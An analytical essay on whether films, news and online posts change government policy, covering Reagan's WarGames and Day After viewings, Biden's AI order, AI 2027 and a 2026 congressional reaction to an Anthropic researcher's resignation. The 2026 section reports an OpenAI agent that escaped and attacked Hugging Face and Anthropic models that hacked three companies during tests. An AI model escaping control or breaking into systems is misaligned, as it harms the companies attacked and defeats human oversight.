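American cable companies began carrying Fox News in some towns years before they did in others. In 2007 Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the channel had raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. This effect is small but could decide a close election.

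Television can also have the opposite political effect from the one its news coverage suggests. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could receive it were more satisfied with the communist government than those who couldn't, probably because they used it for entertainment and escape.

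In earlier work, Strömberg found that American counties with more radio listeners in the 1930s received more money from a federal relief programme, even after he allowed for poverty and unemployment. His explanation is that politicians do more for voters who are likely to hear about it.

The study of disaster relief goes further, because it examines how particular news stories affected particular decisions. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size struck India when there was less competing news. Television covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

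Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Serious disasters attract both reporters and aid, so simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would exaggerate the influence of news. The researchers therefore used the Olympic Games, which take up airtime but don't affect how severe a disaster is. A disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear in the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. They also measured how much time each day's broadcasts gave to their three biggest stories. Disasters received less coverage and less relief when those stories took up more time.

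They estimated from these differences that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points for borderline disasters, those that make the news only when little else is happening. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be as low as 20 points. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst ones receive help with or without coverage and most minor ones never do. This is still probably the best evidence that news changes what a government does. However, the decision was an easy one, because the ambassador could declare a disaster and initially release up to $25,000 without asking Congress to pass anything.

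A similar study of AI would compare incidents that became public on busy and quiet news days. It would need the date and severity of each incident, a measure of competing news, and a record of official responses such as letters to companies, investigations and hearings. Serious AI incidents are far rarer than floods, so any estimate would be imprecise. A bigger problem is that companies often choose when to disclose an incident. If they save the worst ones for busy days, the comparison no longer works. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only incidents that outsiders revealed, but outsiders who want attention also choose when to reveal them.

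Comparing places with different exposure to a film is harder when the film is on a global streaming service, because it becomes available almost everywhere at once. Exposure to a cinema release varies more, because rain on the opening weekend raises attendance in some cities more than in others. Researchers would need ticket sales for each cinema, local weather records, polls large enough to compare districts, and a record of how each district's representative spoke and voted afterwards. Rain changes audience size only modestly, so they would probably miss all but a very large effect.

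### Tracing a single decision

None of these designs can explain why a particular president signed a particular order. To explain a single decision, researchers use process tracing, in which they look for the evidence they would expect to find if each step of a claim were true. Collier writes in *Understanding Process Tracing* that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it well or applying it rigorously.

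In 1997 Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests by how much passing or failing each one should change our minds about a claim. Bennett and Checkel use the same four in *Process Tracing*. The table applies them to an invented claim that a prime minister founded an AI safety agency because she watched a film.

| Test | Evidence to look for | If researchers find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
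| Straw in the wind | She mentioned the film in a speech | The claim is slightly more likely | It is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | She saw the film before she decided | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A drafting memo cites the film as a reason for the agency | The claim is much more likely | It is only a little less likely |
| Doubly decisive | In a complete record of her deliberations, the film is what changed her mind | The claim is confirmed and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

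Hoop tests are often the most useful because they need little more than dates. The claim that Coxon's post started the Senate bill fails one, since Thune was already working on the bill when the post appeared. A doubly decisive test would settle the matter, but BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that the evidence for one is rarely available. Few leaders keep a complete record of their deliberations, and even fewer record what they were thinking.

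Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" beside smoking guns as typical evidence in this kind of research. A confession here would be a prime minister's own statement that a film changed her mind. It deserves more weight if she wrote it in a private diary at the time than if she told it to an interviewer at the film's anniversary screening. It deserves still more if it embarrassed her, because she would have had less reason to invent it.

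### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, makes these judgements more precise. It needs three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The new probability is

prior × likelihood if true ÷ [prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false].

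Suppose we start with a 20% chance that the film mattered to the prime minister's decision. An aide then recalls that the prime minister talked about it for days. We might expect such an anecdote with a probability of 50% if the film mattered and 30% if it didn't, since aides like to tell good stories. The anecdote then raises the chance that the film mattered to (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 29%.

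The next table treats each piece of evidence separately, starting from 20% each time. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the film mattered | Likelihood if it didn't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aide's anecdote | 0.5 | 0.3 | 29% |
| A drafting memo that cites the film | 0.1 | 0.005 | 83% |
| A search that finds no such memo | 0.9 | 0.995 | 18% |

The memo is strong evidence because we would be twenty times as likely to find it if the film had mattered than if it hadn't. Officials seldom cite films in official papers, so even if the film had mattered, we would expect to find such a memo only a tenth of the time. Failing to find one therefore barely changes the probability that the film mattered, and historians who find no mention of a film in the archives shouldn't conclude that it had no influence. The absence of a memo would count for more if the prime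 minister's office habitually recorded every reason for a decision. If that gave us a 0.6 chance of finding a memo when the film had mattered, an empty search would lower the probability to about 9%.

The number most open to dispute is the 0.005. An official who had already decided to recommend the agency might mention the film to make the memo livelier. If that happens in 2% of such cases instead of 0.5%, the memo raises the probability to only 56%. The result also depends on the prior: a sceptic who began at 5% and accepted the original likelihoods would finish at about 51%.

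Several anecdotes are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Three independent anecdotes, each as strong as the aide's, would raise the probability from 20% to about 54%. But if all three aides heard the story from one another, or read it in the same magazine, their accounts together are little more evidence than one. Stories about films and politicians spread especially easily, so researchers need to find out where each version came from before counting it.

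### What if culture makes policies thinkable?

Many scholars of culture would object that this approach looks for the wrong kind of influence. They would say that fiction mainly shapes, over decades, which policies people can imagine or take seriously. Nobody would propose a treaty against rogue AI in a society that could not imagine rogue AI. This influence would have no start date, and no memo would record it. It would also affect the experts who brief ministers, so culture and expertise would not be separate causes.

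This is partly right. The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier’s 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. A briefing might persuade a minister only because a film had already made the subject easy to picture, so the decision needed both. The calculations above assume that the film either mattered or didn't, and researchers who suspect a combination should test it as a separate explanation.

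Slow cultural influence can't explain timing by itself. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and heads of government began to warn about extinction from AI in 2023. Something else must have changed in between, even if the film made the warnings easier to understand.

The claim can also be tested. If fiction made a policy thinkable, people who grew up without that fiction should find the policy stranger or take longer to consider it. Import quotas and censorship kept many Hollywood films out of some countries for decades, so researchers could give people of the same age in different countries an identical warning about AI and ask which remedies seem reasonable. Because the countries differ in many other ways, a stronger comparison would use differences in exposure within one country, as there were around Dresden. Experiments could measure the short-term effect directly. Jones and Paris came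 close by asking which kinds of rebellion people considered justified, which is a question about what seems permissible.

Documents can also provide evidence of influence. If an official paper on AI assumed an odd detail that appears in one film and nowhere in the technical literature, that would be good evidence of borrowing. Scholars of old manuscripts use the same method to work out who copied from whom. They look for shared errors, because two scribes are unlikely to invent the same one independently. A general resemblance, such as a worry about machines that resist shutdown, would not be good evidence, because researchers reached that idea by their own arguments.

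Evidence against the claim that a work changed a policy would include officials discussing the same remedy before the work appeared, or adopting it just as readily where few people knew the work. Governments can also act on an unfamiliar danger without much help from fiction. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though no blockbuster had prepared the public for that danger. A defender of the claim could reply that decades of stories about poisoned worlds had prepared the public in a general way. But if any disaster story counts as preparation, no evidence could weaken the claim, and it would not help explain why governments act on some dangers and ignore others.

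## Have films changed what presidents did?

American presidents can watch almost any film they like in private, at the White House or at Camp David, their retreat in Maryland. Their viewing is a good place to look for evidence of whether films can change policy directly, rather than through voters. But Ronald Reagan watched several hundred films as president, so a few were bound to deal with something his officials were already working on.

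Writers on AI and nuclear weapons most often cite *WarGames* (1983), *The Day After* (1983) and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023). They have credited these films, respectively, with a directive on computer security, a missile treaty and an executive order on AI.

### *WarGames* and the directive on computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into a military computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer controls the military's nuclear missiles and can't distinguish the game from a real war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night.

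Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, pieced together what happened next from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some of the legislators tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

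According to Kaplan, the question set off a series of memos and studies. They ended 15 months later, in September 1984, when Reagan signed a classified order called National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the leading role in protecting the government's computers.

The dates in the archives fit this account. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the directive, with a cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Jimmy Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and the NSA supplied the draft. The main change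 was that the policy would cover computers as well as communications, as we would expect if the film had prompted the rewrite.

The claim therefore passes a hoop test, which means it remains plausible but isn't confirmed. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film, but that counts only slightly against the claim.

There were other reasons to write such a policy in 1983. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network. Kaplan exaggerates when he writes that people ignored Ware's warnings for decades. In *Computer Security Within NSA*, from November 1983, the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, reminded his staff that the agency had opened a Computer Security Center two years earlier on the Pentagon's instructions. He also called the public's growing concern "well founded". In 1978 Carter's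 budget office had told federal agencies to protect their computers, so NSDD-145 was not quite the first national policy on computer security.

Real hackers were in the news too. In August 1983, newspapers reported that a group of young men from Milwaukee, who called themselves the 414s after their telephone area code, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The reports appeared shortly before de Graffenreid's group first met. In September one of the hackers testified to a House subcommittee, which also watched a clip from *WarGames*. The film made the press more interested in the hackers, whose break-ins made its plot look realistic, so it is hard to separate their effects on Washington.

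### Who decided what went into the directive

An official recalls in CIA correspondence from the following winter that the agency's deputy director persuaded the directive's drafters to remove computer security. One would not expect them to do so if Reagan had told his staff to fix the problem he had seen in the film. By February 1984 the NSA had written another draft that restored everything the CIA had opposed.

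The CIA's objections were mainly about agencies' powers and had little to do with whether hackers were dangerous. Its *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* lists the powers that other agencies would lose. The NSA's director would set security standards for the whole government and carry out all its research on the subject, and the CIA would have to give up its own computer security work. Departments might lose the right to buy their own word processors. The CIA also questioned whether a military agency could lawfully protect private information. In April the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency urged the defence secretary to reject a draft marked "final", according to a memo in the CIA files.

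These disputes changed the final text. In the draft of September 1983, a steering group of senior officials would "review and approve" agencies' spending plans for security. In the signed version, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, the group could only make recommendations on telecommunications spending and review computer spending "in aggregate". Officials protecting their budgets, not the film WarGames, shaped these clauses.

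Reagan asked whether someone could break into the computer, and NSDD-145 dealt with interception and unauthorised access. The film also warns against giving a machine control of nuclear weapons. That part of the plot now seems the most relevant to AI, but the directive contained no rule on it.

There is good evidence that Reagan asked his question because of the film. Kaplan also links the question to the directive. Vessey gave the job of answering Reagan to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA, and Latham became the directive's main author. This is close to conclusive evidence that the film spurred work on the subject, although Latham would probably have worked on such a policy anyway, since liaison with the NSA was his job. The film may have brought the directive forward by months or years, but there is much less reason to think it changed its contents.

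Popular versions of the story make stronger claims. The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* presents the screening as when the government began to take cybersecurity seriously, but it relies on Kaplan and so adds no independent evidence. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* advertises recollections from people who watched the film with him, which would be more useful evidence. It also suggests that readers thank the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for the absence of accidental nuclear wars.

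The film's history makes it hard to credit culture alone. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked Ware whether a teenager could really telephone a military computer. Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Reagan thus heard in the film a version of a warning that Ware had first given 16 years earlier. Latham, a friend of Ware's, had also known about the danger for years. The film probably contributed by making the president curious about something his own officials already knew.

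Congress later undid much of the directive. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to a secret presidential order that gave a spy agency power over civilian information. He championed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for most of the government's unclassified computers.

### What *The Day After* did to its audience

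Reagan saw *WarGames* at a private screening, and the public had little to do with what followed. Both Reagan and much of the country watched *The Day After*, so we can examine whether it influenced him directly, through public opinion, or both.

*The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, follows families, students and a doctor around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear war. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million, the largest ever for a television film, while Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, put it at more than 80 million. Films usually have too few viewers to affect a national poll, but by either estimate this one had enough that it could.

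Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop building nuclear weapons, expected *The Day After* to help their cause a great deal. They obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and wrote discussion guides. One told *The New York Times* that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for them. Conservatives expected much the same effect and were alarmed. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

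Neither prediction came true. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll that found support for a freeze was the same after the broadcast as before. According to *Time* magazine, another poll found that viewers became more supportive of Reagan's nuclear policies and thought war less likely. The telephone lines set up for distressed viewers were mostly quiet.

On the evening of the broadcast, Crossen and colleagues telephoned one random national sample before the film and another after it. No other news had time to change people's minds in between, so the comparison is cleaner than one between polls taken months apart. But weeks of publicity had already reached both samples, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the argument about the film, which may have had more influence than the film itself.

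Other researchers questioned the same people before and after the broadcast. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) tried to separate the effect of watching from the effect of the surrounding coverage. They found more change in how people thought and felt about nuclear war than in the policies they supported. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed people in their homes two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how much nuclear war was on their minds and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent one. They concluded that the film had affected viewers more than reports of the opinion polls suggested.

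These results are compatible, since a film can make people think about nuclear war without changing what they want done about it. But viewers chose to watch, and interviewing people beforehand may have made them think about the subject more.

The film also had little room to increase support for a freeze, because by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already told pollsters they were in favour. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked that year, well before the film.

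Reagan's officials also responded quickly. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said it showed why America needed its existing policy of deterrence. Campaigners had proposed a different remedy for the danger in the film. Any poll taken the next day measured the combined effect of the film and Shultz's appearance.

Thousands of viewers telephoned the White House, and more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. Six months later, one high school student told *The New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in her first vote, partly because of the film, while another said that he and his friends considered it a flop. Reagan won re-election in November 1984, carrying 49 of the 50 states.

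### Reagan and the missile treaty

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October, about six weeks before the public saw it. He wrote in his diary that day that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". A private entry written the same day is much better evidence than an aide's later recollection.

In the same entry, Reagan wrote that he wanted to do everything possible to keep a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. A freeze campaigner could have agreed with the second aim, but Reagan saw no conflict between the two. After the broadcast, he told the public that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know".

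Admirers of the film credit it with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, in which the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a popular story, Reagan's administration sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying that his film had played a part. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth that grew out of a letter from a friend.

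Without the telegram, the case rests on the diary and on the fact that the treaty followed four years later. But the treaty's main idea is older than the film. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its equivalent ones. Critics called this "zero option" a ploy, because the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not. Yet both sides accepted recognisably the same bargain in 1987. The freeze that campaigners wanted would have left the Soviet missiles in place.

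Reagan knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe before he saw the film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes how officials briefed him in 1982 on the American war plan and its Soviet counterpart. According to the outline for those briefings, a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if there were no civil defence. That April he said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence he repeated for years. In his "Star Wars" speech in March 1983, he proposed a defence against missiles, partly because he disliked relying on the threat of retaliation.

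Overpeck suggests that the film did affect policy in one way, by making Reagan speed up research on that missile defence. If so, the film helped a programme that most freeze campaigners opposed and that became the main obstacle at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. But Reagan had announced the programme seven months before he saw the film, and his advisers were already studying how to build it. He also went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. The first arrived within days of the broadcast, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

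A more modest claim is that the film helped change Reagan's tone. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech in which he imagined an ordinary Russian couple and an ordinary American couple sheltering from the rain together. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in 1997 that several shocks, including the film, had led him to change course that winter.

Another was Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have mistaken it for preparations for a real attack. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* recounts that on 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. That day Vessey and the defence secretary took him through the American war plan again, and he called it a most sobering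 experience.

It isn't certain how close the two sides came to war. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, later said he had known nothing of an alert, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about how seriously to take the signs. But Reagan took them seriously. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that he wondered whether the Soviets really were frightened of America and said he would like to "go face to face & explore this with them". Nothing he wrote about the film expresses a wish to negotiate nearly as directly.

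The film, the exercise and the briefing all fell within six weeks, so no one can say how much each contributed to the speech in January. Reagan may already have wanted to talk to the Soviets before then. In February 1983 he met their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for about two hours, the first such meeting of his presidency. Political pressure was also building. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, and hundreds of thousands of Europeans were marching against the new missiles. The freeze movement helped create demand for the film, and the script's author drew heavily on the movement's books, so the film was partly a product of the pressure that may also have moved Reagan.

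None of this produced a treaty until after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He had economic reasons to want fewer weapons, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that any agreement on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile defence. The talks then moved quickly. *The Day After* probably wasn't the main cause, because little happened for three years and the remaining obstacle was a Soviet demand.

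Reagan's diary leaves little doubt that the film upset him. The film may have contributed to his change of tone, but his own earlier proposal explains the treaty's content, and Gorbachev's role explains its timing better than the film does.

### *Mission: Impossible* and the order on AI

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed his executive order on AI. An Associated Press report, carried by Fortune that day, described how he became interested in the subject. According to the report, he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI," Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

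Reed implied that Biden was worried before he saw the film, and he did not connect it with any decision, but other writers soon did. Two days later, Fortune reported that the film "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. The Blaze wrote that the film had made Biden more determined to issue it, and said Biden himself had admitted this. In a newspaper column, Millard joked that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise" and wrote that the film had reportedly left the president shaken. All three relied on the same remark by Reed, so they add no evidence to it.

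The events of 2023 leave little room for the film to have started the order:

- On 4 April, Biden discussed the risks and benefits of AI with his council of science advisers.
- That spring, Reed was in contact with Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who had appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media, and was now campaigning about AI.
- On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House, and Biden joined them briefly.
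- On 20 June, Biden met Tristan Harris and other experts in San Francisco.
- On 12 July, the film opened in American cinemas.
- On 21 July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The White House announced that it was already drafting an executive order.

The AP report does not give the date of the screening. Even if Biden saw the film on its first weekend, the White House would have had only days to conceive and announce the order. Michigan Public (2023) described the order as "months in the making". The claim that the film led Biden to want an order therefore fails, or nearly fails, a hoop test.

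The film could still have made Biden more impatient. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told AP that Biden had wanted his officials to work faster than the government normally does. But nobody in the White House linked this to the film, and the British summit at Bletchley Park was a more obvious deadline. It began on 1 November, and signing the order two days earlier gave Vice President Harris, who was about to attend, something to announce.

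Some of the order does resemble the plot. Its reporting and testing rules covered dangerous models, including ones that could evade human control through deception, as the Entity does. The order also required officials to develop guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and the Entity fools the heroes by imitating a colleague's voice.

But people were already discussing every one of these ideas. The companies had agreed to testing and labelling in July. Researchers had warned about deceptive AI for years, and the statement on extinction had appeared in May. Reed told AP that Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could copy a voice from a three-second recording.

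The order also shows no sign of details borrowed from the film. In the film, rival governments try to seize the Entity and use it as a weapon, and the heroes hunt for a key that leads to its source code. The order applied its reporting rule to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that one commentator in *Reactions to the Executive Order* considered the most important part. A lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> covered models trained mainly on biological data. Much of the rest concerned discrimination, workers, privacy and visas for skilled immigrants.

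Reed himself is a better explanation. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of him, reports that he led the work on the order. It traces the policy to a belief he shared with Biden, that technology companies had grown arrogant and that Washington had let them get away with it. Many Democrats thought they had regulated social media too late and did not want to repeat the mistake. A spy film seen over a weekend can't explain that view, though popular culture may have helped spread it, for instance through *The Social Dilemma*.

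Reed's remark is at most weak evidence that the film influenced the order. He was in the room, so he is a good witness to what Biden watched and how he reacted. But he was also promoting the order to journalists on the day of its release, and the story about Tom Cruise was sure to get it noticed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as he had promised during his campaign.

### Three screenings at Camp David

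All three presidents saw these films at the same retreat, with few people present. Public opinion played no part in these viewings. Reagan saw *WarGames* a day after it opened and *The Day After* before it aired, so he couldn't have been responding to viewers' reactions to either. Evidence about audiences, such as the surveys on *The Day After*, can't show whether these films influenced presidents.

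The cases differ in what the president did next. After *WarGames*, Reagan asked a general a question in front of witnesses. A general can't ignore a question from the president, so someone had to investigate it and write an answer, which gave officials who had worried about computer security for years a reason to send their views to their superiors. After *The Day After*, Reagan wrote in his diary, which didn't require anyone to act. Biden watched *Mission: Impossible* with Reed, who was already in charge of the order and already had most of the ideas for it.

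Reagan seems to have found *The Day After* harrowing and *WarGames* entertaining, but *The Day After*, the film with the best documented emotional effect, has the weaker link to a decision. This may be because only *WarGames* left him with a factual question that his staff could answer within a week: "Could someone break into our computers?" *The Day After* raised the question of how to make sure there is never a nuclear war, which has no such factual answer.

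The comparison suggests that a film about AI is most likely to matter when it makes a leader ask about something specific and officials already have an answer they want to give. But there are only three cases, and people picked them because something happened afterwards.

### Leaders who cite popular works about AI

Some leaders have mentioned popular works about AI in public, but no such policy followed. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2019 that AI might bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". He wanted countries to agree on principles for new technologies. The line about terminators shows that he knew the films and expected diplomats to know them too, but not that he was afraid of AI. His government adopted no restrictions on powerful models.

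JD Vance's response to *AI 2027* is more revealing. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027* online in April 2025. It describes a race between America and China to build superintelligence. Readers can choose between an ending in which the Americans keep racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and one in which they slow down long enough to regain control. It was meant as a forecast, but it reads like a thriller and attracted far more readers than a technical report would have.

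In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if the danger became serious enough. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on, and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also hoped that the new pope, Leo XIV, would offer moral leadership on the subject.

The interview is good evidence that someone close to the president had encountered the story and took the question seriously enough to admit uncertainty. But he drew on the part about rivalry with China, already central to the administration's policy, rather than the ending in which slowing down saves everyone. His speech in Paris three months earlier had put opportunity ahead of safety, and he showed no sign of having changed his mind.

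In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It told agencies to remove rules that held the industry back and to speed up the building of data centres. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would have welcomed that research, but researchers and companies had been asking for it long before *AI 2027* appeared.

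## What caused the alarm in the US Congress in September 2026?

Dozens of members of Congress called for action on AI in the three days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The timing suggests that his thread on X was a cause, but AI agents had also broken into several companies' systems over the summer, an election was eight weeks away, and some of the bills that members promoted that week already existed.

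### Washington before the post

In November 2025 Congress was "largely dormant" on AI, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Republican leaders were looking for a way to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, although the Senate had rejected an earlier attempt 99 to 1.

The White House changed course before Congress did, and experts seem to have influenced it more than the public did. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials in the Trump administration. Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the briefing increased officials' anxiety about national security while they were considering an order on reviewing new models. In early June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

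The administration also imposed export controls that month, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The Commerce Department lifted them at the end of June, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its escaped agent was responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two bills that followed within days of the first disclosures. One came out on the day of OpenAI's admission, so its sponsor had probably started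 work on it earlier.

### The thread and the replies

Coxon, who was 27, published seven posts on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces most of them in Croatian. He predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in public admitted their fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic had but was racing anyway because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

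Coxon was also hopeful, because he thought incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. But he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The thread spread much further than earlier warnings of the same kind. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which also accused a company of neglecting safety, had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. (X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so 169 million views means far fewer readers.)

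paddo credits the difference to Coxon's colleagues. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported within hours that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

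That explanation is plausible, since a lone dissenter is easier to dismiss than one whose senior colleagues agree. But a post that millions have already seen also attracts more replies, so its reach probably prompted some of the colleagues' replies. Other people with large followings also helped to spread it. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) lists the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang among those who responded. The press also helped. paddo repeats a finding by sceptics that the Wall Street Journal's exclusive appeared 18 minutes before the thread, which suggests that Coxon had arranged the timing with the newspaper.

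### Three days in Congress

The response in Washington began on Wednesday 9 September. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes a day of competing proposals. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new regulator like those for nuclear power and aviation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on safety. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Hawley said his subcommittee was investigating it.

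By Friday, Solender had found many different proposals but little agreement about which to pursue. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill to require kill switches, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". The House had only four working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader.

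### Which proposals were older than the post?

If the post had created this agenda, the proposals should have appeared after it. The table gives the earliest known date for each.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Earliest known date |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports for the largest developers | Obernolte, Trahan | 4 June, in draft |
| A federal framework for testing models before release | Warner | 21 July |
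| A compulsory kill switch | Lieu, Moran | 23 July |
| A bill on catastrophic risks | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | late July or earlier |
| A House select committee on AI | Lieu, Foster | the week before the post |
| Inquiries into the Hugging Face attack | Hawley, Blumenthal | 9 September |
| Urgent safety talks with China | Van Hollen | 9 September |
| A special session of Congress | Luna | 9 September |
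| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | announced that week, unveiled 23 September |

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on 4 June, then split it into separate bills. The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they formally introduced on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

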